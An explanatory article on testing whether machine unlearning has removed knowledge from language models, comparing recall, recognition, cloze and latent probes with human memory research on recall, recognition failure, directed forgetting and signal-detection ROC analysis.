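# Recall and recognition probes for knowledge removed from language models

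## What does it mean to remove knowledge from a model?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove specific knowledge from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. Developers of large language models use it when a model can reproduce personal data, copyrighted text or information useful for building weapons. They then have to check whether the knowledge is gone, which is difficult because a model that no longer states a fact may still pick it from a list, complete it from a hint, encode it in its internal activity or relearn it unusually fast. Psychologists have long dealt with a similar problem in people, who often recognise a name they could not recall, and their methods for distinguishing kinds of memory are relevant to testing models.

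### How a model holds a fact

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts to make the predictions better fit the training text. If that text states often enough that Paris is the capital of France, training will make "Paris" the likely continuation of "The capital of France is" without a programmer entering the fact.

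Much of a model's knowledge appears to be stored in its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks that recur throughout the network and transform its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the fixed weights in these blocks connect one feature to another, so that strong activation of a feature for a particular athlete, for example, retrieves information associated with him. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) reviews further evidence that MLPs store knowledge, including experiments in which researchers edited individual facts by altering MLP weights.

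A developer cannot necessarily look up a fact in a model and delete it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model is unlike a database because nobody has a clean way to find one training example in the weights and remove it. Knowing roughly where a fact is stored may not help much either. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) describe a controlled experiment in which changing randomly chosen regions of the network achieved unlearning as well as changing the regions supposedly responsible.

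### Why developers want knowledge out

The first motive for removing knowledge from models was privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and machine-learning researchers commonly read it as covering models trained on that data. Bogen and colleagues note that this reading is still debated, and that scrapping a whole model because one person asked would be an extreme way to comply. The second motive was copyright, which led to lawsuits such as the one the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft for training on its articles. The third is safety, chiefly the worry that a model could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

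How thorough the removal must be depends on the motive. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, while for harmful knowledge it may be enough to keep it out of the model's outputs. That is enough only if adversaries have access to nothing but the outputs, because anyone who has the weights can inspect them and train them further.

### The forget set and the retain set

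Researchers define an unlearning task with two datasets. The forget set holds the data or facts that unlearning should remove, and the retain set holds what it must leave intact. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) state in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the altered model should behave like one trained only on the retain set. *LACUNA* (2026) lists four conditions for success. The output on prompts from the forget set must differ substantially from the unwanted answer, the effect must carry over to paraphrases, outputs on the retain set must stay much as they were, and unlearning must require fewer resources than retraining.

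Papers on knowledge removal often use two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP. TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) consists of 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them (continue its training on this small dataset), then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. WMDP (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security.

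TOFU comes with a ready-made forget set. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah et al., 2026) points out that someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song does not know which documents, quotations and near-duplicates among trillions of tokens taught it the song. When the forget sets were built by searching for relevant text, unlearning did not suppress the requested material selectively. Choosing the data in a way that took the evaluation into account nearly eliminated the requested continuations, but also suppressed many that nobody had asked to remove.

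### Three families of methods

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, sort twelve recent methods into three families. All twelve fine-tune the model to minimise the forget loss plus λ times the retain loss, where λ sets the weight given to preservation. They differ in the forget loss.

One family of methods pushes the model's predictions away from the original ones. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses training by raising the prediction error on the forget set, so that the old answers become improbable. It has no built-in stopping point, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon starts producing gibberish. Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimises (2/β) × log(1 + rᵝ), where r is the altered model's probability for the old answer divided by the original model's, and β is a setting. At first, r equals 1 and the push is as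 strong as in gradient ascent. With β at 1, the push falls to about 2 per cent of that strength by the time r reaches 0.01, so the model drifts far more slowly once an answer has become improbable.

Another approach scrambles the model's internal representations of a topic. In representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), Li and colleagues pick a layer of the network and a random direction. On text about the hazardous topic, the forget loss pushes that layer's activations towards a large vector in the random direction, which later layers cannot easily use. The retain loss keeps the layer's activations on ordinary text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model.

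The last family of methods trains the model to refuse. The developer pairs questions from the forget set with replies such as "I don't know" and uses ordinary fine-tuning on the pairs. The model learns a new response to each question, but the training objective does not require any change to the association that produced the old one.

All three start from a trained model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters the training data so that the model never learns the material. Filtering can't handle a deletion request that arrives after training, and it requires the developer to know in advance which text to leave out. Li and colleagues add that users may put the missing knowledge back by fine-tuning.

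### Removal and suppression

Suppression makes knowledge harder to express while it stays in the weights; removal takes it out. Whatever part of the targeted knowledge survives an attempt at removal is residual knowledge. (Usage varies: Bogen and colleagues reserve "removal" mainly for retraining without the data, or for procedures that imitate this, and apply "suppression" to methods aimed at outputs.)

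Methods that freeze the original weights and add a small trainable module clearly leave the old model intact. Methods that change the weights are harder to classify. Ren and colleagues sort methods by what their designers intended, counting gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and RMU and refusal training as attempts at suppression. They also report that no theory guarantees that the gradient-ascent methods remove anything, and that no direct experimental evidence shows that they do. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) classes most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression, where the model merely stops giving the unwanted output under standard prompts. Its scale rises from there through a partial weakening of the knowledge to true forgetting, which would have to withstand an adversary with access to the weights.

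*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested an unlearned model on TOFU by asking for the full name of an invented author born in Kuwait City on a given date. The researchers then repeated the question and supplied the reply up to the word "is", so that only the name was missing. The model now gave the name far more readily, with a leakage score of 0.9. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the words that used to surround the name and had left the name itself largely intact. An evaluator who tried only the bare question would have overestimated how much the model had forgotten.

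### One fact, five probes

Evaluators therefore use several kinds of probe, which the examples below apply to a single fact. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned models on invented facts, one of which is that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned it from paraphrased sentences such as "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali". The open question and the yes/no question below are based on theirs. The other three items test the same fact in formats common elsewhere, with made-up names as wrong answers.

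| Probe | Item | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Recall probe (open question) | What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease? | The reply names Hoibalbali |
| Recognition probe (yes/no) | Is Hoibalbali the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease? | "Yes" here, and "no" when a wrong drug takes its place |
| Recognition probe (four options) | Which drug cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease? (A) Tarquombela (B) Hoibalbali (C) Weldaroomi (D) Jissanvodo | The model chooses B |
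| Cloze probe | A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is ____ | The model writes "Hoibalbali", or gives it a higher probability than the other names |
| Latent probe | The true statement and false variants of it, with no question to answer | A small classifier tells true from false using the model's activations alone |

A recall probe requires the model to produce the answer. A recognition probe shows the model the answer, and the model only has to accept or choose it. A cloze probe gives the model a statement with a gap to fill. A latent probe reads the model's activations instead of its answers.

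A model that agrees with everything would pass the yes/no item, so Davidson and colleagues also put false candidates to their models. The wrong options need to be plausible. In their example, a model can dismiss "Banana" as France's capital far more easily than "London". The cloze item above repeats a training sentence word for word, so success on it could reflect little more than memory for that string of words. The latent probe's classifier has to be trained on facts other than the Hoibalbali statements. Otherwise, it could learn the answer from its own training and reveal nothing about what the model knows. To avoid this, Li and colleagues trained their latent probe on half of the WMDP questions for each topic and tested it on the other half.

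### Five things "the model still holds the fact" can mean

In the simplest sense, a model knows a fact if it can produce it now. For example, it answers "Hoibalbali" when someone asks for the cure. This sense matters first to a person worried about what a chatbot will tell strangers.

It may instead mean that the model recognises the fact, accepting Hoibalbali when someone proposes it and rejecting the alternatives. Davidson and colleagues link generating and verifying facts to recall and recognition in human memory, and in their experiments models learned to verify facts before they could generate them. Or it may mean that the model completes the fact from a cue, as the unlearned TOFU model did with the Kuwaiti author's name. A model might do the same with the first syllable of "Hoibalbali".

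The remaining two claims are about what is inside the model. One is that the fact can be read from the activations, even if no prompt brings it out. The other is that the model can relearn the fact quickly. It answers correctly after a few training sentences about Axzazari, while a model new to the fact would need many more. The difference in the number of sentences is called the relearning savings.

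Establishing one of these claims does not establish the others. For example, a model trained to reply "I don't know" to every question about Axzazari fails the open question, but there is no particular reason to expect that training to make it fail the cloze item or to remove the fact from its activations. An evaluator could report that the knowledge "is gone" based on the open question, or that it "is still there" based on a latent probe, and both reports could be accurate.

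### The never-trained reference

Scores on each of these tests should be compared with those of a model that never learned the fact, rather than with zero. A model that was never trained on the word "Hoibalbali" will still choose it from four options about a quarter of the time. If that model also says yes to the yes/no item 60 times in 100, because it tends to agree in general, then an unlearned model's 60 yes answers in 100 give no evidence that it retains the fact.

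The natural standard for removal is a never-trained reference, a comparable model whose training data did not include the targeted facts. This standard follows from the aim of unlearning, which Ren and colleagues formulate as minimizing the distance between the output distributions of the unlearned model and a model retrained without the forget set. Their formula covers only outputs, so a model that still stored the facts but perfectly suppressed them would satisfy it. To judge the claims about activations and relearning, an evaluator also has to run the latent probe and the relearning test on the reference model.

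Matching the reference also doesn't guarantee safety. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model trained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman might still produce something resembling him, because models generalise beyond their data. A model could similarly produce a hazardous fact that follows from harmless ones.

For TOFU, the reference model takes little compute to train. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned further copies of the model on only the retained authors, then used a statistical test to compare these "retain models" with the unlearned ones. For knowledge that a large model learned in its original training, the equivalent is a second training run, which is often too expensive, and in principle each new deletion request requires another. The developer would also have to find every passage in the training data that conveys the fact. A model trained on filtered data can serve as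 the reference for whatever the filter removed, provided someone has trained one of comparable size.

Without a reference, evaluators compare a model's score with chance. After RMU, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr scored 31.2 per cent on the biosecurity questions in WMDP, down from 63.7 per cent. Guessing would yield 25 per cent, and Li and colleagues describe such scores as near random. But comparison with chance cannot show whether the six points above it are residual knowledge or what any model with ordinary knowledge of biology would gain by ruling out unlikely options.

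Invented facts avoid the difficulty, since the same model before fine-tuning was never trained on text about Hoibalbali. But Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their facts entered the models late, in short sentences cleaner and denser than natural text, so a method that works on Hoibalbali may do worse on something a model learned from thousands of scattered documents. The paper is also public, so later models may well have Hoibalbali in their training data, and the invented facts would then lose their advantage.

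## Why can people recognise what they cannot recall?

Psychologists test human memory in ways that resemble the recall, cloze and recognition probes for models. In free recall, people study a list of words and then write down as many as they can remember. In cued recall, they also get a hint, such as a word's category or the word paired with it on the list. In a recognition test, they see the studied words mixed with new ones, called lures, and say which ones they studied. Wilson and Criss (2017) define recognition as identifying whether an item occurred in a specific context, and recall as generating the items that occurred there.

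People usually do better at recognition than at recall. Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, gives the two standard explanations. A recognition test leaves fewer answers to choose from, which makes a lucky guess more likely. Recognition also requires less information. A person who remembers only that a surname was long and Polish may be able to pick it from a list but cannot write it down.

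### What a hint can bring back

A person who cannot recall something may have lost the memory or may be unable to find it. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, call a memory available if it is still in storage, and accessible if the person can retrieve it in the conditions of the test. They played recordings of word lists to high-school students and analysed the results of 929 of them. The lists had 12, 24 or 48 words, and each word or group of words followed the name of its category, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon". Half the students in each class then wrote down what they remembered without seeing the category names, while the other half had the names in their answer booklets. Both halves had learned the words under the same conditions, so any difference in their scores had to come from retrieval.

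The category names raised recall on all nine kinds of list, although the gain was not significant for the list with only three categories. The gain was largest for 48 words from 48 categories, where average recall rose from 15.7 words to 35.5. Students who were first tested without the category names remembered more when they received them on a second test, but never as much as those who had the names from the start.

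Lucky guesses could explain little of this. On the list with the smallest significant gain, students with hints wrote down 3.1 more words than those without, and Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that only 0.16 of those would match the list by chance. The actual gain was 1.7 correct words. Tulving and Pearlstone preferred comparing recall with and without hints to comparing recall with recognition, because a recognition test presents the whole item and so cannot show that the person had enough information to reproduce it.

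People also have some sense of what they could retrieve with more help. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart asked people general-knowledge questions, had them judge whether they would recognise the answers they could not give, and then gave them a multiple-choice test. Their judgements predicted the results better than chance. This feeling of knowing, which is most vivid when a name is on the tip of the tongue, does not have to come from a memory of the missing answer. Someone who knows most of the world's capitals may expect to recognise Burkina Faso's for that reason alone.

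### Generating a candidate and then checking it

Two-stage theory, an influential explanation set out by Walter Kintsch in 1970 and developed by John Anderson and Gordon Bower in 1972, treats recognition as a part of recall. A person trying to recall a list first generates candidate words and then checks whether each was on the list. A recognition test supplies the candidate, so the person only has to check it. The probability of recalling a word is therefore the probability of generating it multiplied by the probability of recognising it once generated. Someone who generates 60 per cent of the studied words and recognises 80 per cent of those will recall 48 per cent of the list.

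The theory made sense of the odd finding that people tend to recall common words better but recognise rare ones better. A common word comes to mind easily, which helps people generate it. But they have met it in so many other places that they have more trouble connecting it with a particular list.

In *A propositional theory of recognition memory*, Anderson and Bower (1974) explain how recognition might work. Someone who studies the word "dog" stores the statement that they studied it in that list and attaches the statement to their concept of a dog. They also store whatever else they noticed, such as that their stomach was gurgling or that they imagined the dog chasing a cat. At the test, the word leads them to the concept and then to these statements. If the connection with the list is missing, they may still infer the answer, with less confidence, from knowing that their stomach gurgled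 all through that list. A "yes" on a recognition test can therefore be partly an inference, and Anderson and Bower criticise the common assumption that such tests measure pure memory strength.

Two-stage theory makes a strong prediction. If people check every candidate before they report it, they should recognise every word that they can recall.

### Words that people recalled but failed to recognise

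Tulving's 1968 experiment had already produced exceptions. Sixteen psychology students learned 48 pairs such as TOOTH-ACHE and AIR-PORT until they could go through the whole list twice, giving the second half of every pair in response to the first. Then, with no time limit, they ticked the second halves they recognised in an alphabetical list of 96 words. On average they failed to tick 4.6 of the 48 words they had just recalled, and ticked fewer than one wrong word.

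Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson found a much larger effect in 1973. Hannon and Craik (2001), in *Encoding specificity revisited*, describe the procedure, which had four phases:

1. People studied pairs such as whisky–WATER, in which the first word was only weakly associated with the second. They had to learn the capitalised word, and the instructions mentioned that its partner might help them later.
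2. They saw a new word with a much stronger association, such as "lake", and wrote down six words that it brought to mind. WATER was often among them.
3. They looked through their own six words and circled any that they recognised as capitalised words from the first phase.
4. They saw the original cues again, such as "whisky", and tried to recall the capitalised words.

In Tulving and Thomson's first experiment, people recognised only 24 per cent of the studied words they had generated, yet recalled 63 per cent when they saw the original cues. Someone could write down WATER, fail to circle it as a studied word, and then recall it when given the cue "whisky". Psychologists call this recognition failure of recallable words.

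The two percentages have different bases, because the first covers only words that people generated. A stricter measure is the share of recalled words that the same people had recognised. *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory* (Muter, 1978) reports that Tulving and Sandor Wiseman compared this share with the overall recognition rate in 40 conditions from 12 experiments. If p is the proportion of all studied words that people recognise, the proportion of recalled words that they recognise is close to p + 0.5(p − p²). For example, if people recognise half of all the words, the formula predicts that they recognise 62.5 per cent of the words they can recall. Two-stage theory predicts 100 per cent, whatever the value of p.

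Tulving and Thomson explain this with the encoding specificity principle, which holds that a cue helps only if its information became part of the memory when the person formed it. "Whisky" led people to store water as something to drink, but "lake" later brought it to mind as something to swim in. Thomson and Tulving had reported a related result in 1970, when weak associates present during study helped people recall words but strong associates absent during study did not.

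On this view, the word shown in a recognition test is a cue, and sometimes a poor one. Tulving argued in 1968 that recall can exceed recognition only when the two tests provide different cues. If the students had seen TOOTH beside ACHE in the recognition test, they would have done at least as well as they did in recall. Similarly, if an unlearned model fails a multiple-choice question, the human results give no reason to assume that it would also fail an open question containing a better cue.

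Anderson and Bower defended the two-stage theory by arguing that people attach a memory to one meaning of a word instead of to the word itself. They cited an experiment in which people who had studied "strawberry jam" were much less likely to recognise "jam" when it appeared in "traffic jam". In the same way, "lake" might lead people to check the wrong sense of "water". If so, words with only one common meaning should show little of the effect. When Lynne Reder, Anderson and Robert Bjork repeated part of Tulving and Thomson's experiment, the effect almost disappeared for rare words such as "rhinoceros".

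A shift in meaning seems to be only part of the explanation. Hannon and Craik point out that in the original data nobody recognised WATER, COLD or LIGHT, although at least 13 people had generated each word. People recognised QUEEN and BUG more than half the time. Hannon and Craik then varied the relation between cue and target. A cue for WOMAN could be similar in meaning, like "female", or contrasting, like "man". People recognised 46 per cent of the words when the study cue and the later cue were both similar, and 53 per cent when both were contrasting. Recognition fell to 32 per cent when a contrasting cue was followed by a similar one, as they had predicted. But it stayed at 46 per cent when a similar cue was followed by a contrasting one, which they had not predicted.

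Alternatively, some successful recall may involve no memory of the list. The Psychonomic Society's *Fickle memory! Why can I recall a thing but not recognize it?* discusses research that links recognition failure to semantic priming, in which earlier exposure makes related words come to mind more easily without any awareness of the exposure. A person might then answer "water" to "whisky" because the word feels like a natural reply. The answer would count as correct in cued recall, but the person would have no memory of the list by which to recognise the word.

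### Familiarity and recollection

George Mandler argued in 1980 that people can recognise something in two ways, whereas two-stage theory treats recognition as a single check. In his example, a passenger on a bus is certain of having seen a man before but cannot say where, and only after some thought remembers that he is the butcher from the supermarket. The immediate certainty is familiarity, a graded sense of having met something before. Remembering the supermarket is recollection, the retrieval of specific details. Familiarity may be enough for a "yes" on a recognition test, but it gives a person nothing to write down in free recall.

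One way to separate the two is to ask people which they are experiencing. Gardiner (1988) used a technique that Tulving had proposed three years earlier. People mark each word they recognise as "remember" if they can recollect something about studying it, or "know" if they are sure of it without recollecting any such detail. Words that people had produced themselves during study received more "remember" responses than words they had only read, while "know" responses hardly differed. John Gardiner and Alan Parkin later had some people study words while also keeping track of a series of high, medium and low tones. This distraction reduced "remember" responses but barely changed "know" responses.

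These reports depend on how people interpret their own experience. Larry Jacoby's process-dissociation procedure, published in 1991, uses two sets of instructions instead. People first see one group of words and then hear another. In the inclusion condition, they say "yes" to any word from either group. In the exclusion condition, they say "yes" only to words they heard, so they should reject any word they recollect seeing. If they say "yes" to a seen word, they have made an error, which Jacoby attributed to familiarity without recollection.

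If R is the probability of recollecting a seen word and F the probability that it is familiar enough to accept, and if the two are independent, then:

- inclusion = R + F(1 − R)
- exclusion = F(1 − R)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives R, and F is the exclusion rate divided by 1 − R. If people accept 70 per cent of the seen words under inclusion and 30 per cent under exclusion, R is 0.40 and F is 0.30 / 0.60, or 0.50.

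The estimates assume that recollection and familiarity are independent, and that people are equally willing to say "yes" under both instructions. Critics have questioned both assumptions. The procedure also defines recollection narrowly. Someone may remember sneezing when a word appeared, but not whether they saw or heard it. This is a recollection, but it does not help them exclude the word, so the equations count their "yes" as familiarity.

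Andrew Yonelinas reviewed 30 years of this research in 2002 and found that different methods led to broadly similar conclusions. Familiarity is faster than recollection, and divided attention impairs it less. People with amnesia lose much more recollection than familiarity, although many lose some of both. Several reports describe patients with damage largely confined to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, who had poor recollection but apparently normal familiarity.

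A patient known as N.B. showed the opposite pattern. Surgeons had removed parts of her temporal lobe, including much of the perirhinal cortex, but left the hippocampus in place. Her recollection was intact but her familiarity was impaired, whether measured with remember/know judgements, ROC curves or tests that forced quick responses.

### Could there be only one kind of memory strength?

Single-process theories explain many of the same results without two kinds of memory. In these theories, the memory of each word has a strength, and people set two thresholds on that scale. They answer "know" when the strength falls between the thresholds and "remember" when it is above the higher one, so "remember" means that the memory is strong.

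A single memory strength with two thresholds can account for results that seem to require separate processes. If more careful study strengthens every word, some words will rise from "know" to "remember" while others rise from unrecognised to "know", so the number of "know" responses may barely change, as Gardiner found. Amnesia that weakens all memories could reduce "remember" responses most, because few words would still reach the higher threshold for "remember".

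N.B.'s case is harder to explain by weaker memory, which should not reduce familiarity while leaving recollection intact. When researchers matched her overall performance with that of a patient who had lost the hippocampus, the two still showed opposite patterns. But the researchers made that match after the fact, and the comparison involves very few patients. Recordings from single neurons in people with epilepsy also make it harder to assign familiarity and recollection to separate brain regions, because hippocampal neurons responded to familiar items whether or not the person recollected anything about them.

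The evidence from patients favours two processes, though not decisively. The dispute has limited practical importance because both theories allow a person to accept a correct answer without being able to recall any detail about it. They disagree about whether this reflects a weaker form of the same memory or a different kind of memory.

### What happens when people try to forget

Experiments on directed forgetting are closer to unlearning, because they test what people remember after being told to forget something. In the list method, people study a list, and then the experimenter tells some of them to forget it, perhaps saying it was only for practice, and tells the others to keep remembering it. Both groups study a second list. The experimenter then unexpectedly asks everyone to recall both lists.

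People in the forget group usually recall less of the first list than the other group, and more of the second. But if the final test is recognition, they often recognise words from the first list as well as the other group does. Ralph Geiselman, Robert Bjork and David Fishman (1983) tested whether people recall less of the first list because they stop rehearsing it, by mixing words that people had to learn with words that they only had to rate for pleasantness. An instruction to forget reduced later recall of both kinds, although people had no reason to rehearse the words they were rating. Geiselman and colleagues concluded that the instruction had made the words harder to retrieve while leaving them in memory.

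The pattern depends on how the experimenter gives the instruction. In the item method, a signal to remember or forget follows each word. Barbara Basden, David Basden and Gary Gargano compared the two methods in 1993 and found that the item method reduced recognition as well as recall. The usual explanation is that people wait for the signal before trying to learn the word, so they never learn the unwanted words properly. This is closer to filtering a model's training data than to removing knowledge from a trained model.

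Even with the list method, instructions to forget sometimes impair recognition. This tends to happen when the test requires memory of the context, and the instructions can also make people worse at saying which list a word came from. In 2003 Elizabeth and Robert Bjork showed that the remaining familiarity can mislead people. Participants studied the names of unknown people and later judged whether various names were famous. They mistook the studied names for famous ones more often if they had been told to forget them, presumably because the names still seemed familiar but they no longer remembered why.

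People might also withhold words they think they are supposed to have forgotten. Colin MacLeod tested this in 1999 by offering people money for any further words they could produce from the ones they had been told to forget. They produced almost none, which suggests the words really had become hard to recall.

### From studied lists to general knowledge

Most of these experiments concern episodic memory, or memory for events in a person's own life. The participants already know the word "water", and the experimenter is testing whether they remember that it was on a particular list. Facts such as the capital of France belong to semantic memory, or general knowledge, which a person can use without remembering how they learned it. A language model's facts are more like semantic memory. An evaluator who asks whether Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari wants to know whether the model has learned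 this fact, regardless of which sentence it came from.

Muter's 1978 experiment shows that at least one of the findings extends to general knowledge. He gave 54 students a list of 16 famous surnames and 16 others, with nothing to study beforehand, and asked them to circle the surnames of people who had been famous before 1950. The students then tried to recall the same 16 famous surnames from a first name and a short description. They had failed to recognise 53.4 per cent of the names they later recalled, and they recalled significantly more names than they recognised. Each of the 16 names was recalled by at least two students who had failed to recognise it. Caution about circling names is unlikely to explain this, since the students wrongly circled other names 78 times in total, more than twice the number of wrong names they gave in the recall test.

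The result also fitted Tulving and Wiseman's formula, which they had derived only from studied lists. Muter suggested that psychologists might not need two separate memory systems to explain it. But his materials were particularly likely to produce the effect. He chose surnames common enough to fill at least half a column of the Toronto telephone directory, so a name like Davis on its own could easily bring to mind a neighbour instead of a historical figure. A distinctive name such as Hoibalbali would probably be much less likely to do so. The recognition test also came first, which may have made the names easier to recall.

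Recollection and directed forgetting are harder to apply to models. A "remember" response and Jacoby's exclusion test both rely on a person's memory of when or how they encountered a word, and ordinary questions about a model's factual knowledge do not test anything comparable. In directed forgetting, people are told to forget and must do it themselves, whereas unlearning changes the model's weights directly and can damage the stored information as well as access to it. Intact recognition in people who were told to forget therefore does not establish that an unlearned model will still recognise a fact.

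## How does an ROC curve separate memory from bias?

In recognition tests of both people and models, a responder that says "yes" to a true statement may know that it is true, or may say "yes" to almost anything. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a responder can tell true statements from false ones and how much evidence it requires before saying "yes". The theory comes from research on perception and has been central to the study of recognition memory since the early 1960s.

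### Sensitivity and criterion

A yes/no test mixes true items with false ones. In a memory experiment, the true items are studied words and the false ones are lures. In a test of a model, they might be the Hoibalbali statement and versions of it that name a wrong drug. A "yes" to a true item is a hit, and a "yes" to a false item is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the proportion of true items accepted, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the proportion of false items accepted.

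The theory assumes that every item gives the responder some amount of evidence that the item is true. True items provide more evidence on average, but the amounts overlap, because some false items seem plausible and some true ones left only a faint memory. In the simplest version, the evidence for true items and the evidence for false items follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same spread. The responder says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold called the criterion.

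Nobody can observe the evidence directly, but under these assumptions the two rates reveal both the distance between the distributions and the position of the criterion. The calculation uses the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the normal distribution, in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

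- d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
- c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the means of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those means. The responder is reluctant to say "yes" when c is positive and says it readily when c is negative.

Suppose that two models judge the same true and false statements:

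| | H | FA | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.5 |

Both models distinguish true statements from false ones equally well, but model B requires more evidence. An evaluator who looked only at the hit rates would wrongly conclude that model A knows much more. If model B were model A after an attempt at unlearning, the hit rate would have fallen by 34 points without any loss of sensitivity.

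Both models are right 67 per cent of the time, so the percentage of correct answers does not show the difference in criterion either. Dong and colleagues found a real pair like this when they tested whether models call an external tool at the right times. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi often called it when it should not have.

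d′ has no finite value if a responder accepts every true item, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of items. A perfect hit rate on 100 items then becomes 0.995, with a z of about 2.6, while a perfect hit rate on 1,000 items has a z of about 3.3. When the hit rate is close to 1, d′ therefore depends partly on the length of the test.

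A single pair of rates can also mislead when the two distributions differ in spread or shape. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Tim and John, who each see 1,000 old objects and 1,000 new ones. Tim calls 900 of the old objects and 500 of the new ones "old", which gives a d′ of 1.28. John calls 800 old objects and 150 new ones "old", for a d′ of 1.88. John's memory seems better, but if Tim becomes as cautious as John, he accepts 850 old objects and only 100 new ones, which is more old objects and fewer new ones than John accepts. Tim's d′ is now 2.32, although his memories are the same as before. The numbers are hypothetical but based on data from a real experiment.

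### From confidence ratings to a curve

A fairer comparison would show each person's hit rate at many false-alarm rates. The ROC curve does this by plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lenient. (ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic.)

Researchers can obtain the whole curve from one test by asking for confidence ratings. As Yonelinas (1994), in *Receiver-Operating Characteristics in Recognition Memory*, explains, a scale with six ratings yields five points. To get the strictest point, the researcher counts only the most confident "yes" answers as acceptances. The next point adds the second most confident answers, and so on. A responder with a d′ of 1 might produce these results on 100 true and 100 false items:

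| Ratings counted as "yes" | True items accepted | False items accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (sure yes) | 31 | 7 |
| 5 or 6 | 50 | 16 |
| 4 to 6 | 69 | 31 |
| 3 to 6 | 84 | 50 |
| 2 to 6 | 93 | 69 |

Counting all six ratings as "yes" would accept every item, so it adds no information. Models A and B both lie on this curve, B at the second point and A at the fourth. A responder with better discrimination would have a higher curve, while one that only said "yes" more often would move along the same curve. To test a model, an evaluator can replace the ratings with the probability the model gives to "yes" and vary the probability required for acceptance.

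The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises the ROC in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true item has more evidence than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A responder that cannot tell them apart has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks true items higher has an AUC of 1. With a d′ of 1 and equal spreads, the AUC is 0.76. Joining the five points above with straight lines gives about 0.75, because the lines run slightly below the true curve. AUC does not require the evidence to follow a normal distribution. Researchers also use it to score classifiers that take a model's activations as input.

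### Why forced choice needs no criterion

In a forced-choice test, the responder sees one true item with one or more false ones and has to pick the true one. It can choose the item with the most evidence, so it does not have to decide how much evidence is enough. A cautious responder and a lenient one with the same sensitivity should therefore get the same score.

The expected score depends on both d′ and the number of options, m. The responder is correct when the evidence for the true item exceeds the evidence for all m − 1 false ones. With equal spreads, the probability of this is:

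P(correct) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)ᵐ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at a given value and Φ is the proportion of the distribution below that value. When d′ is 1, the responder chooses correctly about 76 per cent of the time from two options, where chance is 50 per cent, and about 55 per cent of the time from four, where chance is 25 per cent. Both scores reflect the same sensitivity, so an evaluator should convert scores to d′ before comparing tests with different numbers of options.

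If there is no preference for either position, the expected score on a two-option test equals the AUC, since both give the chance that a true item has more evidence than a false one. Brady and colleagues recommend two-option tests as the default for researchers who only want to know which memories are stronger, and full ROC analysis when a yes/no test is necessary.

A model can still be biased in a forced-choice test. It may favour option A whatever that option contains, which lowers its score unless its evidence for the correct answer is strong enough to overcome the preference. Forced choice also does not measure the model's criterion, which matters to anyone who wants to know what the model will agree to in ordinary use.

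### What shape should the curve have?

Theories of recognition memory predict different ROC shapes. The differences are easier to see in a z-ROC, which plots z(H) against z(FA). If both distributions are normal with the same spread, the z-ROC is a straight line with a slope of 1 that crosses the vertical axis at d′.

| Model | Hit rate for a given false-alarm rate | ROC | z-ROC |
|---|---|---|---|
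| High-threshold | p + (1 − p)FA | Straight | Curved |
| Equal-variance | Φ(d′ + z(FA)) | Curved and symmetrical | Straight, slope 1 |
| Unequal-variance | Φ((μ + z(FA)) / σ) | Curved and asymmetrical | Straight, slope 1/σ |
| Dual-process | R + (1 − R)Φ(d′ + z(FA)) | Curved and asymmetrical, starting at a hit rate of R | Slightly U-shaped, average slope below 1 |

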